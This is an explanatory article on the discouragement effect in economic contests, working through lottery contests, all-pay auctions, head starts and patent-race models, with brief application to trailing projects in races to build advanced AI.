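# The discouragement effect of large leads in contests

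## What a contest is and how a competitor can respond to being behind

The discouragement effect is the tendency of a competitor that is far behind in a contest to reduce its effort or quit, because further effort is unlikely to be worthwhile. Economists first analyzed it in lobbying and patent races, and later looked for it in laboratory experiments and professional sport. It is also relevant to races to build advanced AI, where a trailing project has to decide whether to continue and how much care to take if it does.

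Suppose a research team learns that its rival is two years ahead in a race where only the first to finish will earn much. The team can continue with a smaller budget, or close the project and move its people to something else. It can try to catch up by hiring, borrowing and working weekends. It can also gamble by switching to a method that will probably fail but would put it in front if it worked. Some of these responses can be combined. For example, the team may halve its budget and spend what remains on the riskier method.

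The laggard's choice matters mostly to the team and its backers if the technology is harmless, but it matters to everyone else if a hasty version could do serious damage. If the laggard quits, there is one fewer dangerous project, and the leader may also feel less pressure. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as it would with no rival. Such a leader could use its two-year lead for testing, though nothing obliges it to. If the laggard spends more, it shortens the lead and may hurry both sides. The effect of cutting the budget is harder to judge, because the team has to drop some work, and testing is easier to drop than the product.

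Whether a team that is behind stays in the contest depends partly on what it would get by leaving (its outside option) and partly on what happens to losers. If the winner takes everything, a team far behind has little reason to stay, while a decent second prize may keep it working. If losing is itself harmful, as in a war, the side close to defeat can have more reason to fight than the side close to victory.

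### Effort, prize and the rule for winning

In economics, a contest is a competition in which each side spends something for a chance at a prize and, win or lose, cannot recover what it spent. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee, 2024) uses "effort" for whatever the competitors spend, whether money, time or staff. *Dynamic Contests* (Konrad, 2010) defines a competitor's payoff as its chance of winning times the value of the prize, minus its effort.

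A team deciding whether to quit a contest should compare its expected winnings with the cost of staying in. If the prize is worth 100 and staying in costs 20, a 30 percent chance of winning gives an expected payoff of 10. A 15 percent chance gives minus 5, so the team should quit even if it has nothing better to do. How much effort it should make depends instead on how much the next unit of effort raises its chance of winning. A team with poor odds still has good reason to try if it can improve them with little effort. Being behind therefore discourages effort only where it also makes further effort less productive, which depends on how effort affects the chance of winning in that contest.

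Economists call the rule that turns effort into chances of winning the contest success function. In a lottery contest, also called a Tullock contest after the economist Gordon Tullock, each side's chance equals its share of total effort, so a team that puts in 10 units of effort against a rival's 30 wins a quarter of the time. In an all-pay auction the highest effort always wins, so the same team has no chance. Chowdhury and colleagues describe a family of rules in which luck matters less and less, from a pure draw, where effort makes no difference, through the lottery to something close to the all-pay auction. Konrad finds discouragement strongest where luck plays little or no part, which makes sense because a competitor who is behind relies mostly on luck to win.

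Many contests last more than one round. In a multistage race, competitors meet in a series of smaller contests, and the first to win a fixed number of them takes the prize. A men's final at Wimbledon, for example, goes to the first player to win three sets. One competitor can therefore be ahead before the end, and in tennis the gap is the difference in sets won. For patent races, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, measure a firm's position by the expected time left until it makes the discovery, assuming both firms have the same costs. A two-year gap by this measure is a small disadvantage if the leader has twenty years of work left, but it leaves the follower almost no chance if the leader has only six months left.

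### Equilibrium and backward induction

Each side's best effort depends on what the other does, so analysts usually look for an equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines as a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own. If two equal teams each spend 25 in a lottery contest for a prize of 100, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 25. If one team raised its spending to 35 while the other stayed at 25, it would win about 58 percent of the time, but its expected payoff would fall to about 23. If it cut its spending to 15 instead, its expected payoff would be 22.5. Neither team can do better by changing its spending alone, so 25 each is an equilibrium. An equilibrium need not describe how real people behave, and Chowdhury and colleagues report that subjects in lottery experiments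 tend to spend more than the equilibrium amount.

Theorists solve a race with several moves by backward induction. They work out what a player would do at the last decision, take that as settled, then solve the decision before it, and so on back to the start. The textbook chapter *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* includes a race small enough to solve in one's head. Two players take turns, and on each turn a player may stand still at no cost, take one step at a cost of 1, or take two steps at a cost of 4. The first to reach the finish line gets a prize worth a little over 6. If both stand still in succession, the race ends without a winner.

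Suppose the leader is two steps from the finish line, the laggard is three steps away, and it is the laggard's turn. A competitor can take at most two steps per turn, so the laggard cannot finish now, but the leader can finish on its next turn. Taking both steps at once would cost the leader 4, which is less than the prize is worth, so it will do so if the laggard threatens to finish first. Any step the laggard takes would therefore be wasted. It stays still, and the leader finishes one step at a time for a total cost of 2. A one-step lead is enough to end the competition here because the leader could take two steps at once, even though it never has to.

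Money already spent is irrelevant to this reasoning. Suppose both players begin four steps from the finish, and the first pays 4 to take two steps at once, expecting the other to give up. If the other does the same, the first player should pay another 4 to finish, even though the prize will not cover the total of 8. It would lose less than 2 overall by finishing, compared with 4 by stopping. By this standard, a laggard is wrong to cite its past investment as a reason to continue, although real organizations often do.

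The example also assumes that each player knows the other's costs and position exactly. The chapter suggests that a player unsure of its rival's costs may think it has some chance of winning, and that both may stay active until one has seen enough to lose its optimism. The team in the opening example has learned that it is two years behind, and the analysis would be different if it only suspected this.

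### Weaker, behind, or up against a strong rival

A team two years behind is often also weaker, and almost by definition it has a strong rival. Being behind, being weaker and having a strong rival can each occur without the others, and they may have different effects.

A weaker competitor has a lasting disadvantage, because it finds effort harder, achieves less with the same effort, or values the prize less. A competitor that is behind has made less progress than its rival, which can happen to anybody. In Konrad's races, two identical players start level, one wins an early round, perhaps by luck, and from then on their incentives differ. Facing a strong rival is a separate matter that depends on the opponent, and can change from one contest to the next.

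The equilibrium formulas for the lottery contest in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) show how much this matters. The starting point is again two teams that value the prize at 100 and spend 25 each.

| Value of the prize to team A | Value to team B | Effort of A | Effort of B | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 100 | 200 | 22 | 44 | 67 |
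| 50 | 100 | 11 | 22 | 33 |

In the middle row, only team A's opponent has changed, and team A's effort falls slightly, from 25 to about 22. In the bottom row, team A itself is weaker, and its effort falls by more than half. Neither team is behind in any row, because this is a single contest and both start from zero.

The last column shows that total effort rises in one unequal contest and falls in the other, even though Team A does less in both. In the familiar account, which Chowdhury and colleagues give, the weaker side becomes discouraged and the stronger side then eases off too, so total effort falls. Drugov and Ryvkin dispute this, showing that in single-round contests inequality may raise or lower total effort depending on the model and on how the inequality arises. They conclude that the discouragement effect has no robust theoretical foundation in such contests. Their objection concerns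 total effort, however, and the weaker side's effort still falls as the sides grow more unequal in the four examples they list where only relative strength counts (one of the four needs an ordinary assumption about how luck is distributed). In two of these examples, the stronger side works harder at the same time.

An employer who runs a promotion contest cares about total effort, because all of it is useful to the firm. Someone worried about a trailing project that might release something dangerous cares first about what that project does. Findings about total effort can't be assumed to hold for the trailing competitor, or vice versa.

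Experiments can separate these conditions better than history can. March and Sahm (2016), in *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, had people play lottery contests against opponents of different ability. Compared with an even match, subjects put in less effort against a stronger opponent and the same effort against a weaker one. So a stronger rival discouraged people even when nobody was behind, but favorites did not relax. The evidence from sport is more mixed. Drugov and Ryvkin cite studies in which a star's presence made other golfers and chess players perform worse, and others in which it made sprinters and swimmers perform better.

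### Gambling and cutting corners

A gamble is a choice, separate from effort, that widens the spread of possible results, often while lowering the average. In the model in *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025), each contestant chooses both how hard to work and the distribution of the random shocks to its output.

The team that is 24 months behind could use its usual method, which would reliably win back 6 months before the race ends. It could also try an untested method that has a one-in-ten chance of winning back 30 months and otherwise gains nothing, for an average of 3. The untested method is half as good on average, but it is the only one that can win. The leader has no reason to use it, because steady progress is enough. A large gap might therefore lead a laggard to choose riskier methods even as it becomes less willing to spend.

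Corner-cutting means leaving out safety work to save time or money, which raises the chance of an accident. It is sometimes a gamble, but the two are different. A team can gamble without endangering anyone, for instance by trying an unusual mathematical approach that would waste a year if it failed. A firm that skips a month of tests to ship a month sooner may be acting dangerously, but it isn't necessarily gambling in the sense above, because its gain in the race is predictable. The accident risk may also fall mostly on people outside the contest, so that it hardly affects the competitor's payoff.

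The effect of skipping safety work on a trailing team's position depends on what the team gains from it. Suppose it saves three months. A team one month behind would then be two months ahead, unless the leader did the same, while a team 24 months behind would still be 21 months behind and have gained almost nothing. If the benefit is speed, the temptation to skip safety work should be greatest in close races, and the leader will feel it too.

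Now suppose that cutting safety lowers costs. A team that puts its expected winnings at 10 would quit if continuing cost 12, but would stay if dropping its safety staff reduced the cost to 8. The saving doesn't bring the team any closer to the leader, but the team continues, with less care, a project it would otherwise have abandoned out of discouragement. This could happen even when the team is quite far behind, provided it still has some chance of winning.

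The remaining possibility is that skipping checks makes results more variable, because the team takes an unproven design straight to full scale and either makes a large advance or fails badly. Cutting corners is then a gamble, and it becomes more appealing as the gap grows, for the same reason the untried method did. Anyone who models a dangerous race has to choose one of these possibilities, sometimes without saying so, and the choice largely determines whether the reckless competitor in the model is far behind or a close second.

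### Where the idea came from

Corchón's *The theory of contests* traces the field to work on rent-seeking by Tullock in 1967 and 1980 and by Anne Krueger in 1974. Rent-seeking is the effort people make to obtain privileges such as licenses or protection from competitors. Tullock was puzzled that lobbyists spend so little compared with what is at stake.

Research on patents raised the question of how leaders and laggards behave. Fudenberg and colleagues (1983) reviewed two groups of models that reached opposite conclusions. In one, firms competed hard until the discovery, because past research had no effect on present chances and so nobody could get ahead. In the other, even the smallest lead made the other firms drop out. Fudenberg and colleagues looked for the cases in between, where firms compete while they are nearly even and the follower drops out once the leader is far enough in front.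 Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, added chance to both sides' progress. In their main model, the follower makes less effort than the leader, and both make more as the gap narrows.

Konrad's 2012 survey, *Dynamic Contests and the Discouragement Effect*, identifies discouragement as a common feature of races, tugs-of-war, knockout tournaments and repeated fights over an office. He uses the term broadly, for any case in which the effort needed for future fights reduces the value of winning now. Even equally matched competitors can be discouraged in this sense. In a knockout lottery contest, a place in the final is worth only a quarter of the final's prize, although each finalist has an even chance of winning it. Konrad uses the same reasoning to offer an answer to Tullock's puzzle, since a privilege that its owner must defend repeatedly is worth less than it appears.

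Experimenters more often use the narrower meaning, a fall in the effort of whoever is weaker or behind. Drugov and Ryvkin accept that various models predict this fall in contests with several rounds, where a follower who wins the next round has at best drawn level and must compete again. They suspect that this result also depends on exactly how theorists model the rounds.

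## A single contest in which one side starts ahead

In the simplest contest, two sides choose their efforts at the same time, each knowing how strong the other is, and one of them wins after a single round. Even in this contest, a weaker side responds differently from a side that is behind, and the response also depends on how much luck affects the result.

### A weaker side in a lottery contest

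Suppose side A values the prize in a lottery contest at 100 and side B at only 25, and let a and b stand for their efforts. A's chance of winning is its share of total effort, so its expected payoff is 100a/(a + b) − a. If A adds one small unit of effort, its expected winnings rise by about 100b/(a + b)², while the unit costs 1. A should go on adding effort until the gain has shrunk to match the cost. B follows the same rule with its own value, so in equilibrium

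100b = (a + b)² and 25a = (a + b)².

It follows that 100b = 25a, so A spends four times as much as B. Putting a = 4b into the first equation gives 100b = 25b², so B spends 4 and A spends 16. For any two values v₁ and v₂, the same steps give the first side's effort as v₁²v₂/(v₁ + v₂)².

B spends 4, far less than the 25 that each side spends when both value the prize at 100, but most of the drop comes from B's own low value. If both sides valued the prize at 25, each would spend 6.25, so the opponent's strength accounts only for the fall from 6.25 to 4. A also spends less, 16 instead of 25, because B spends so little.

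The rule for when to stop adding effort also gives a side's best response to its rival's effort. If a side values the prize at 100 and expects its rival to spend y, its best effort is √(100y) − y. That is 16 when the rival spends 4, rises to 25 when the rival spends 25, and falls back to 16 when the rival spends 64. Kirkegaard (2024), in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, describes this hump as an iconic image in contest theory and connects it with a 1987 analysis by Avinash Dixit. When its rival spends more, the side more likely to win should increase its effort, while the side more likely to lose should reduce its effort. An observer who sees only that a side spent 16 therefore can't tell whether it is a comfortable favorite or a discouraged underdog.

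A side can also be weak because its effort achieves less. In the model that March and Sahm tested, both sides value the prize equally but differ in ability, and in equilibrium they spend the same amount. If both value the prize at 100 and B's effort counts for only a quarter as much as A's, each spends 16 and B wins a fifth of the time. B had the same odds when it valued the prize at 25, but it spent only 4. At the same odds, then, a side that lacks ability spends much more than one that lacks motivation.

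### A head start in the same contest

A head start is an advantage that counts toward winning and requires no effort during the contest. *Head Starts in Contests* (Siegel, 2011) mentions firms that begin with more advanced technology, incumbent politicians, and workers whose years of service count toward promotion. Suppose again that both sides value the prize at 100, and give A a head start of h, measured in the same units as effort. A's score is now a + h, and its chance of winning is its score divided by the sum of both scores.

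B's best reply depends only on A's total score, not on how much of it came from the head start. With no head start, both sides would score 25. If A starts with 16, it can reach 25 with 9 units of effort, and B still puts in 25. For any head start h up to 25, A reduces its effort by h, B's effort doesn't change, and each side still wins half the time.

A could keep spending 25 and have better odds, but it spends less because a unit of effort is worth its cost only up to a score of 25, and the head start already supplies part of that score. In *Optimal Favoritism in All-Pay Auctions and Lottery Contests*, Franke, Leininger and Wasser (2018) solved the lottery contest with head starts for any number of competitors. They found that a head start is a perfect substitute for effort for anyone still making an effort, so the leader reduces its effort by the full amount of the head start.

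When the head start h is above 25, A spends nothing, because its score is already higher than the one it would choose to reach by spending. A's score is then h, and B's best reply is to spend √(100h) − h, which is 21 at a head start of 49, 9 at 81 and zero at 100. At 49, the two scores total 70. One more unit from A would add 100 × 21/70², or about 0.43, to its expected winnings, which is less than the 1 it would spend. One more unit from B would add 100 × 49/70², which is exactly the 1 it would spend, so 21 is B's best choice. B wins 30 percent of the time at a head start of 49 and 10 percent of the time at 81. At 100, even B's first unit of effort would only just return what B spent on it, and every later one would return less.

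A head start therefore has no effect on the laggard until it equals the effort the leader would have made in an even contest. Beyond that point the laggard's spending falls, but slowly at first, and at a head start of 36 the laggard still spends 24. The laggard outspends the leader over the whole range up to 100.

Much of this depends on the leader easing off. Suppose A has a head start of 24 but has already hired its staff for the year and will spend 25 regardless. A's score is then 49, so B should cut its effort to 21. If A had been free to cut its own effort, the same lead would have had no effect on B. A laggard deciding whether to continue should therefore consider the leader's current effort as well as the size of its lead.

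### When the higher effort always wins

Hillman and Riley (1989) and Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993) modeled lobbying as an all-pay auction, where the higher effort, or bid, always wins. When the sides are close, there is no equilibrium in fixed bids. If B were sure to bid 60, A would bid slightly more, and B would then do better to outbid A or bid nothing. In equilibrium, each side therefore chooses its bid at random. If both sides value the prize at 100 and neither has a head start, each is equally likely to bid any amount from 0 to 100. The average bid is 50, and neither side expects to make a profit.

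*The Value of Information in Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions* (Seel, 2013) presents a result, first established by Konrad in 2002, for a contest in which A has a known head start of h over B. B will never bid more than 100, because that is what the prize is worth. It will also never bid between zero and h, because it would lose and still have to pay. A can guarantee a win by raising its score to 100, which costs 100 − h and leaves a profit of h. In equilibrium, A earns exactly h.

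The probabilities follow from these limits. A must be willing to choose any score between h and 100, so each of these scores must earn it the same profit, h. A score of s costs A s − h, so its chance of winning with that score must be s/100. The chance that B bids no more than h is therefore h/100, and because B makes no small losing bids, this is the chance that it stays out. Otherwise, B is equally likely to bid anything from h to 100. A similar argument for B, which expects no profit from any of its bids, shows that A spends nothing with probability h/100 and otherwise spends enough to raise its score to somewhere between h and 100.

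If A has a head start of 50, B stays out half the time. When B does compete, it bids between 50 and 100, or 75 on average, so its overall average is 37.5. A also spends nothing half the time and otherwise spends 25 on average, so its overall average is 12.5, a third of B's.

The probabilities can also describe a large number of teams in B's position, none of which chooses at random. Among a hundred such teams, average spending would be 37.5, a quarter less than in an even contest, because about fifty would quit. The other fifty would spend 75 each on average, which is half as much again as in an even contest. B's first 50 units of effort only cancel the head start, so a team should spend nothing unless it is willing to spend more than 50, and it has to spend well over 50 to have a good chance of winning. At a head start of 80, about eighty of the hundred teams would quit and the remaining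 twenty would spend 90 each on average.

The table compares the two contests when both sides value the prize at 100. The all-pay figures for effort are averages.

| Head start | Lottery: leader's effort | Lottery: laggard's effort | All-pay: leader's effort | All-pay: laggard's effort | All-pay: chance that the laggard stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 0% |
| 25 | 0 | 25 | 28 | 47 | 25% |
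| 49 | 0 | 21 | 13 | 38 | 49% |
| 81 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 17 | 81% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Once the head start is large, the laggard's average effort, as a share of effort in an even contest, falls by similar amounts in the two columns, but the laggard behaves quite differently in each. In a lottery, the laggard can reduce effort gradually as the head start grows and quits only at the largest head starts, because even a small effort gives some chance of winning, whereas in an all-pay auction a small effort gives none.

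Valuing the prize less has a different effect from starting behind. If A values the prize at 100 and B at 25, with no head start, B stays out three quarters of the time. A stronger opponent makes B stay out more often, but when B competes it still bids 12.5 on average, as it would against an opponent who also valued the prize at 25. Overall, B averages about 3 and A averages 12.5. Siegel shows that in all-pay auctions generally, including those with several identical prizes, stronger competitors spend more when their advantage is a higher value for the prize, and less when it is a head start.

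When three competitors vie for two equal prizes, the one furthest behind can choose which rival to try to beat. If the prizes are worth 100 each and the head starts are 90, 50 and 0, Siegel's formulas imply that the last competitor stays out half the time. About 18 percent of the time it bids between 50 and 68, which can beat the second competitor but never the first, and about 32 percent of the time it bids above 90 and competes against both. If the leader's head start is 60 instead of 90, the last competitor still stays out half the time, but whenever it competes it bids at least 75. Siegel calls this "all-or-nothing" behavior and attributes it to facing two strong opponents with similar head starts. So a laggard may do best to aim for second place when the leader is far ahead of everyone, but it loses this option when the front-runners are close together.

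All these results assume that the laggard knows the size of the lead. Seel also studied a laggard that knows only how likely each size is. Suppose the lead could be anything from zero to 95, with every value equally likely. A bid of b would beat an idle leader with probability b/95, so its expected winnings would be a little more than b. Every bid looks worthwhile, and in equilibrium B bids exactly as if there were no lead. If the lead could be anything up to 105, every bid would lose money on average and B would never compete. No real organization is so sensitive, and the switch is this sharp largely because the model leaves out luck. Still, it shows that a modest change in beliefs about the leader can have a larger effect than a modest change in the lead itself.

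### Whether inequality lowers total effort

Drugov and Ryvkin argue that inequality between the two sides can raise or lower total effort (working paper 2020; *Review of Economic Design*, 2025). They divide models of one-round contests into two classes. In models with relative types, only the comparison between the two sides matters, so doubling both sides' ability leaves their efforts unchanged. In models with absolute types, the level matters too. For example, two equal sides work harder if both come to value the prize more.

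With relative types, every even contest has the same total effort, so any difference in the total must come from inequality. Inequality can lower the total or raise it. In the ability model above, total effort falls from 50 to 32 when one side's effort counts for four times as much as the other's. Drugov and Ryvkin also construct a contest in which total effort rises. Each side's output is its effort plus luck, and costs grow with the square of effort. The advantage makes the stronger side's effort count for more and the weaker side's count for less, by the same factor. An advantage of 10 percent raises the stronger side's effort from 1 to 1.1 and lowers the weaker side's from 1 to about 0.91, so the total rises slightly, from 2 to 2.01.

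This example is weak evidence against a large literature. In the working paper's version, the cost of effort uses up all the expected winnings even when the sides are equal, so with any inequality the weaker side would do better to quit. The calculation, however, assumes that both keep competing. Doubling the range of luck fixes this problem by making an even contest profitable for both sides. An advantage of 20 percent then raises one side's effort from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowers the other's from 0.5 to about 0.42, and both still want to compete. Total effort rises by less than 2 percent, which disproves a universal claim but is hardly a reason for organizers to seek out mismatches.

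The argument about absolute types is more damaging. In a lottery contest with unequal values, total effort is half the harmonic mean of the two values, an average that gives extra weight to the smaller one. Values of 100 and 25 give a total effort of 20. Whether inequality has lowered effort depends on which even contest we compare this with.

| Value to each side in the even contest | Total effort in the even contest | Total effort with values of 100 and 25 | Effort of each side in the even contest | Weaker side's effort with values of 100 and 25 |
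|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 20 | 25 | 4 |
| 62.5 | 31.25 | 20 | 15.6 | 4 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| 25 | 12.5 | 20 | 6.25 | 4 |

When one side values the prize at 100 and the other at 25, total effort is more than a third lower than if both valued it at 62.5, the ordinary average. It is the same as if both valued it at 40, the harmonic mean, and higher than if both valued it at 25. None of these baselines is correct in general, so a claim that inequality reduces effort means little without a stated baseline.

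Head starts raise the same difficulty, because they reduce total effort even when the two sides are equal. In the lottery contest, a head start of 20 for one side reduces total effort from 50 to 30. If each side instead has a head start of 10, both spend 15, and the total is again 30. As long as both sides make some effort, the total falls because head starts replace effort, regardless of who has them.

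An organizer who wants more total effort may even prefer that the weaker side do nothing. If the two sides value the prize at 100 and 25, Franke and colleagues' formula recommends giving the weaker side a head start of 25. The stronger side then spends 25 to keep up, while the weaker side spends nothing and wins half the time. Total effort rises from 20 to 25. Removing a very strong competitor can also raise total effort, because its presence discourages everyone else. Kirkegaard cites this principle, which Baye, Kovenock and de Vries discovered in 1993 for all-pay auctions. If three lobbyists in such an auction value a favor at 100, 25 and 24, only the first two compete, and they spend about 16 between them. If the politician bars the first, the other two spend about 24.

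### The effort of the laggard itself

Drugov and Ryvkin's objection weakens the claim that a weaker side makes less effort much less. In the last table, the weaker side makes an effort of 4 in the unequal contest and more than 4 in every even contest, including the one where its own value stays at 25. Kirkegaard finds the same pattern beyond the lottery contest, in a broad family of contests where effort and luck together determine performance and the best performance wins. If the underdog becomes weaker or values the prize less, both sides reduce their effort. If the favorite becomes stronger, the gap between their efforts widens. Total effort can rise or fall, as Drugov and Ryvkin argue, but Kirkegaard's results support the familiar account of the weaker side.

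His result for two competitors requires that luck affect both in the same way, so that either could match the other's prospects by making the same effort. It may fail if one team's results are inherently more erratic, for instance because it works on less conventional ideas. The family also leaves out cases where the winner harms the loser. In one of Drugov and Ryvkin's own examples, which fits such a case, a stronger rival makes defeat worse. This raises the stakes equally for both sides, and the weaker side works harder in response. If each side's strength is 0.5, each makes an effort of 0.125. If only the rival's strength doubles, both efforts rise to about 0.19.

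When a side is behind rather than weaker, the prediction depends on how the lead enters the model. In the lottery contest, a moderate head start leaves the laggard's effort unchanged and reduces the leader's. *Offsetting Distortion Effects of Head Starts on Incentives in Tullock Contests* (2024) contrasts this with contests that rank competitors by effort plus head start plus luck, where both sides make equal efforts despite the lead. Their efforts are equal because extra effort changes the result only when the finish is close, which is equally likely for both. As the lead grows, a close finish usually becomes less likely, so both sides reduce their effort. If each side's luck is spread evenly over the same range and costs grow with the square of effort, a lead half as wide as that range halves both efforts compared with no lead, provided luck matters enough that both sides still compete.

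A team that is two years behind might therefore do best to carry on as before in the lottery contest but to halve its effort in the ranking contest. The models differ in how the leader's past work affects the value of new work. In the lottery contest, it makes new work less valuable to the leader but does not change the value of the laggard's new work until the leader has stopped altogether. In the ranking contest, it reduces the value of new work by the same amount for both sides.

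## A patent race that a slight head start can end

In a race that unfolds over time, a small head start can end the competition. It makes little difference in the single-round contests above, where the laggard usually carries on or cuts its effort slightly. Fudenberg and colleagues showed how a head start can end a race between two firms that are identical except that one began its research a little earlier.

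In their first model, a firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment rises with its experience, meaning the total time it has spent on the research. Research costs c per unit of time, and the patent, worth V, goes only to the first firm to make the discovery. Firms can't speed up their research, so each one decides only whether to continue, and a firm that stops can't return. A firm with no rival would expect a profit, but two firms would each expect a loss if both kept going until one made the discovery.

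### Why the laggard leaves at once

Suppose the patent is worth 100 and research costs 10 a year. A firm cannot make the discovery in its first four years of work. After that, it has a constant chance of success, with an average wait of five years. Ignoring interest, a lone firm pays 40 for the first four years and 50 on average for the rest, so it expects a profit of 10. If two level firms both get through the first four years, the average wait until one succeeds is two and a half years. Each then pays another 25 on average for an even chance at 100, which is an expected gain of 25. But each has already paid 40, so over the whole race each expects to lose 15.

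Money already spent is irrelevant to the decision to continue, so the firms' prospects improve as they go. Two level firms would break even after 18 months, when each would have another 25 to pay before reaching a position worth 25 to it. Suppose instead that one firm starts a month before the other. It breaks even slightly sooner, about 17½ months after it began, because it will have a month in which only it can make the discovery. The laggard has to keep paying during that month with no chance of success, and it breaks even about two months after the leader.

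From month 17½, then, the leader will stay even against a rival that never quits, and the laggard would lose money by staying against such a leader, so the laggard must leave by that month. Both firms can work this out on the first day. The leader will therefore stay, because it knows that it will soon be alone and that the laggard's presence until then costs it nothing, since neither firm can succeed before year four. By staying, the laggard would only be paying for more than a year of work that it is going to abandon, so it does best to quit immediately.

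If either firm could succeed early on, the argument would need more steps. Shortly before it breaks even, the leader stays because it risks only a small loss and is about to have the race to itself. The laggard should therefore quit a little before the leader's break-even date. Repeating the argument moves the laggard's exit earlier each time, until it reaches the start of the race. The length of the head start doesn't matter, because the leader always breaks even first. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, where preemption means driving a rival out, or keeping it out, by being ahead, and ε stands for an arbitrarily small amount.

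The laggard in the example quits even though it would win about 49 percent of the time if both firms stayed to the end. It quits because only one firm can make a profit, and the head start determines which one. If the patent were worth 140, both could make a profit, and a laggard one month behind would stay. The leader would then need a head start of between seven and eight months to drive it out. How far behind a competitor can fall before it quits therefore depends heavily on whether the prize is large enough to support both.

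### Overtaking in a race with two stages

The laggard in this model can get lucky and make the discovery first, but until then it can never have more experience than the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues use "leapfrogging" to mean passing the leader in progress, not winning by luck while still behind. They argue that a laggard will compete only if it has some hope of leapfrogging.

Dividing the research into two stages, such as a preliminary invention and then a patentable design, can make this possible. Suppose the patent is worth 100. The first stage costs 16 a year and takes a firm four years on average, while the second costs 10 a year and takes two. Assume for now that experience within a stage doesn't help. A firm that reaches the second stage alone expects to spend 20 more and win 100, so its position is worth 80. If both firms reach it, one of them finishes after a year on average,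 so each expects to spend 10 for an even chance at the patent, and the position is worth 40 to each.

When both firms are in the first stage, one of them finishes it after two years on average. Each firm spends an average of 32 for an even chance at a position worth 80, so each expects to gain 8 if the loser of the first stage then quits. The loser does quit, because another year of first-stage work would cost 16 and give it roughly a one-in-four chance of reaching a position now worth only 40. If the loser stayed in regardless, each firm would expect to lose about 3 over the whole race. The race can therefore still profitably support only one firm, but both compete until the first breakthrough.

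If experience helps in the first stage, one firm can be ahead before either has made a breakthrough. The laggard's choice then depends on a cut-off, the amount of first-stage experience that would keep a firm in the race after its rival reached the second stage. Until the leader has that much experience, the laggard can drive it out by finishing the first stage first. Once the leader has passed the cut-off, it would stay and try to catch up, so the same breakthrough is worth less to the laggard.

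Fudenberg and colleagues find three possible outcomes. The laggard quits at once if its chance of a breakthrough before the leader reaches the cut-off is too small to justify the cost. Otherwise it works at least until the leader reaches the cut-off, unless the leader finishes the first stage sooner. If neither firm has finished that stage by then, the laggard quits unless it would profit from a race in which both firms stay to the end. If it stays, it leaves only if the leader finishes the first stage before the laggard reaches the cut-off. A longer head start makes staying less attractive, because the laggard will have less experience when the leader reaches the cut-off.

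If experience helps only in the second stage, both firms again compete in the first. The firm that loses the first stage either quits immediately or gives itself a limited time to catch up.

Dividing a project into stages doesn't guarantee competition, however. If the firms could spend as much on the first stage as they hoped to gain from winning it, a slight lead would again end the race at the start.

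### Work that rivals see late

A laggard can also overtake a leader that is slow to notice what the laggard is doing. In Fudenberg and colleagues' third model, the firms choose their efforts at the same time in each period, each knowing only what the other did in earlier periods. Suppose one step costs 1, two steps at once cost 4, and the patent is worth 20. If both firms reach the finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and if they have gone equally far, each has an even chance of winning.

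When the leader is one step from the finish and the laggard two, the laggard can tie only by taking two steps while the leader takes one. If the leader were sure to take one step, the laggard would pay 4 for an even chance at a patent worth 20. If the leader were sure to take two, the laggard would quit, and the leader would have wasted money on the second step. In equilibrium, both therefore randomize. The leader takes two steps 60 percent of the time and one step otherwise. The laggard quits 70 percent of the time and takes two steps otherwise. The laggard wins the patent 6 percent of the time and makes no profit on average.

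A laggard two or more steps behind always quits, however valuable the patent. It could at best reduce the gap to one step in one period, and being one step behind is worth nothing on average. A more valuable patent also does little for a laggard one step behind. If the patent in the example were worth 40, the leader would take two steps 80 percent of the time, and the laggard would quit 85 percent of the time. Fudenberg and colleagues remark that a larger reward raises the laggard's expected effort, but their formula for its chance of quitting implies that a larger reward lowers that effort here.

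The largest gap at which the laggard still competes depends on how long the firms take to see each other's work. If this delay is halved, and each firm can do only half as much before its rival sees it, the laggard competes only when it is at most half a step behind. As the delay shrinks to zero, so does this gap, until the firms compete only when they are level, as in the first model. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar limit in a race to develop a dangerous technology, where each firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers AI companies' unreleased models, which let a company build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

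Fudenberg and colleagues think a firm that is slightly behind could still have a positive expected profit if there is enough uncertainty about the discovery and a long enough delay.

Secrecy also affects what the leader does. In *Chasing Contests* (2024), a competitor needs two breakthroughs before a deadline, and the leader already has one. If nobody announces the laggard's progress, the laggard works from the start and quits at a certain date unless it has made its first breakthrough. The leader rests at first, then starts work later and continues to the end. Meanwhile, it can only estimate whether the laggard has caught up.

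### Final exits, second prizes and variable effort

Fudenberg and colleagues assume that a firm that stops can't return, mainly to rule out arrangements that firms could sustain by threatening each other in a race with no fixed end. They say that a version with a fixed number of periods doesn't need this assumption, since a firm that pauses only falls further behind. Moscarini and Squintani (2007), in *Competitive Experimentation with Private Information*, defend the assumption because a firm that abandons a line of research closes facilities and dismisses its team, and seldom goes back.

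It matters more that neither firm can commit in advance to staying in the race. If the laggard could commit to continuing whatever happened, the leader would expect to lose money by racing to the end and would drop out instead. A program with a guaranteed ten-year budget might have this advantage even if it started last.

The result also requires that the loser get little or nothing. In the first example, suppose the patent is worth 100 and a firm still in the race when its rival makes the discovery gets a second prize. If that prize is worth slightly more than 30, both firms can expect a profit, so both stay. This works only if a firm has to stay in the race to get the second prize. If a firm that had quit could copy the invention just as easily, the prospect of copying would give it no reason to keep paying for research.

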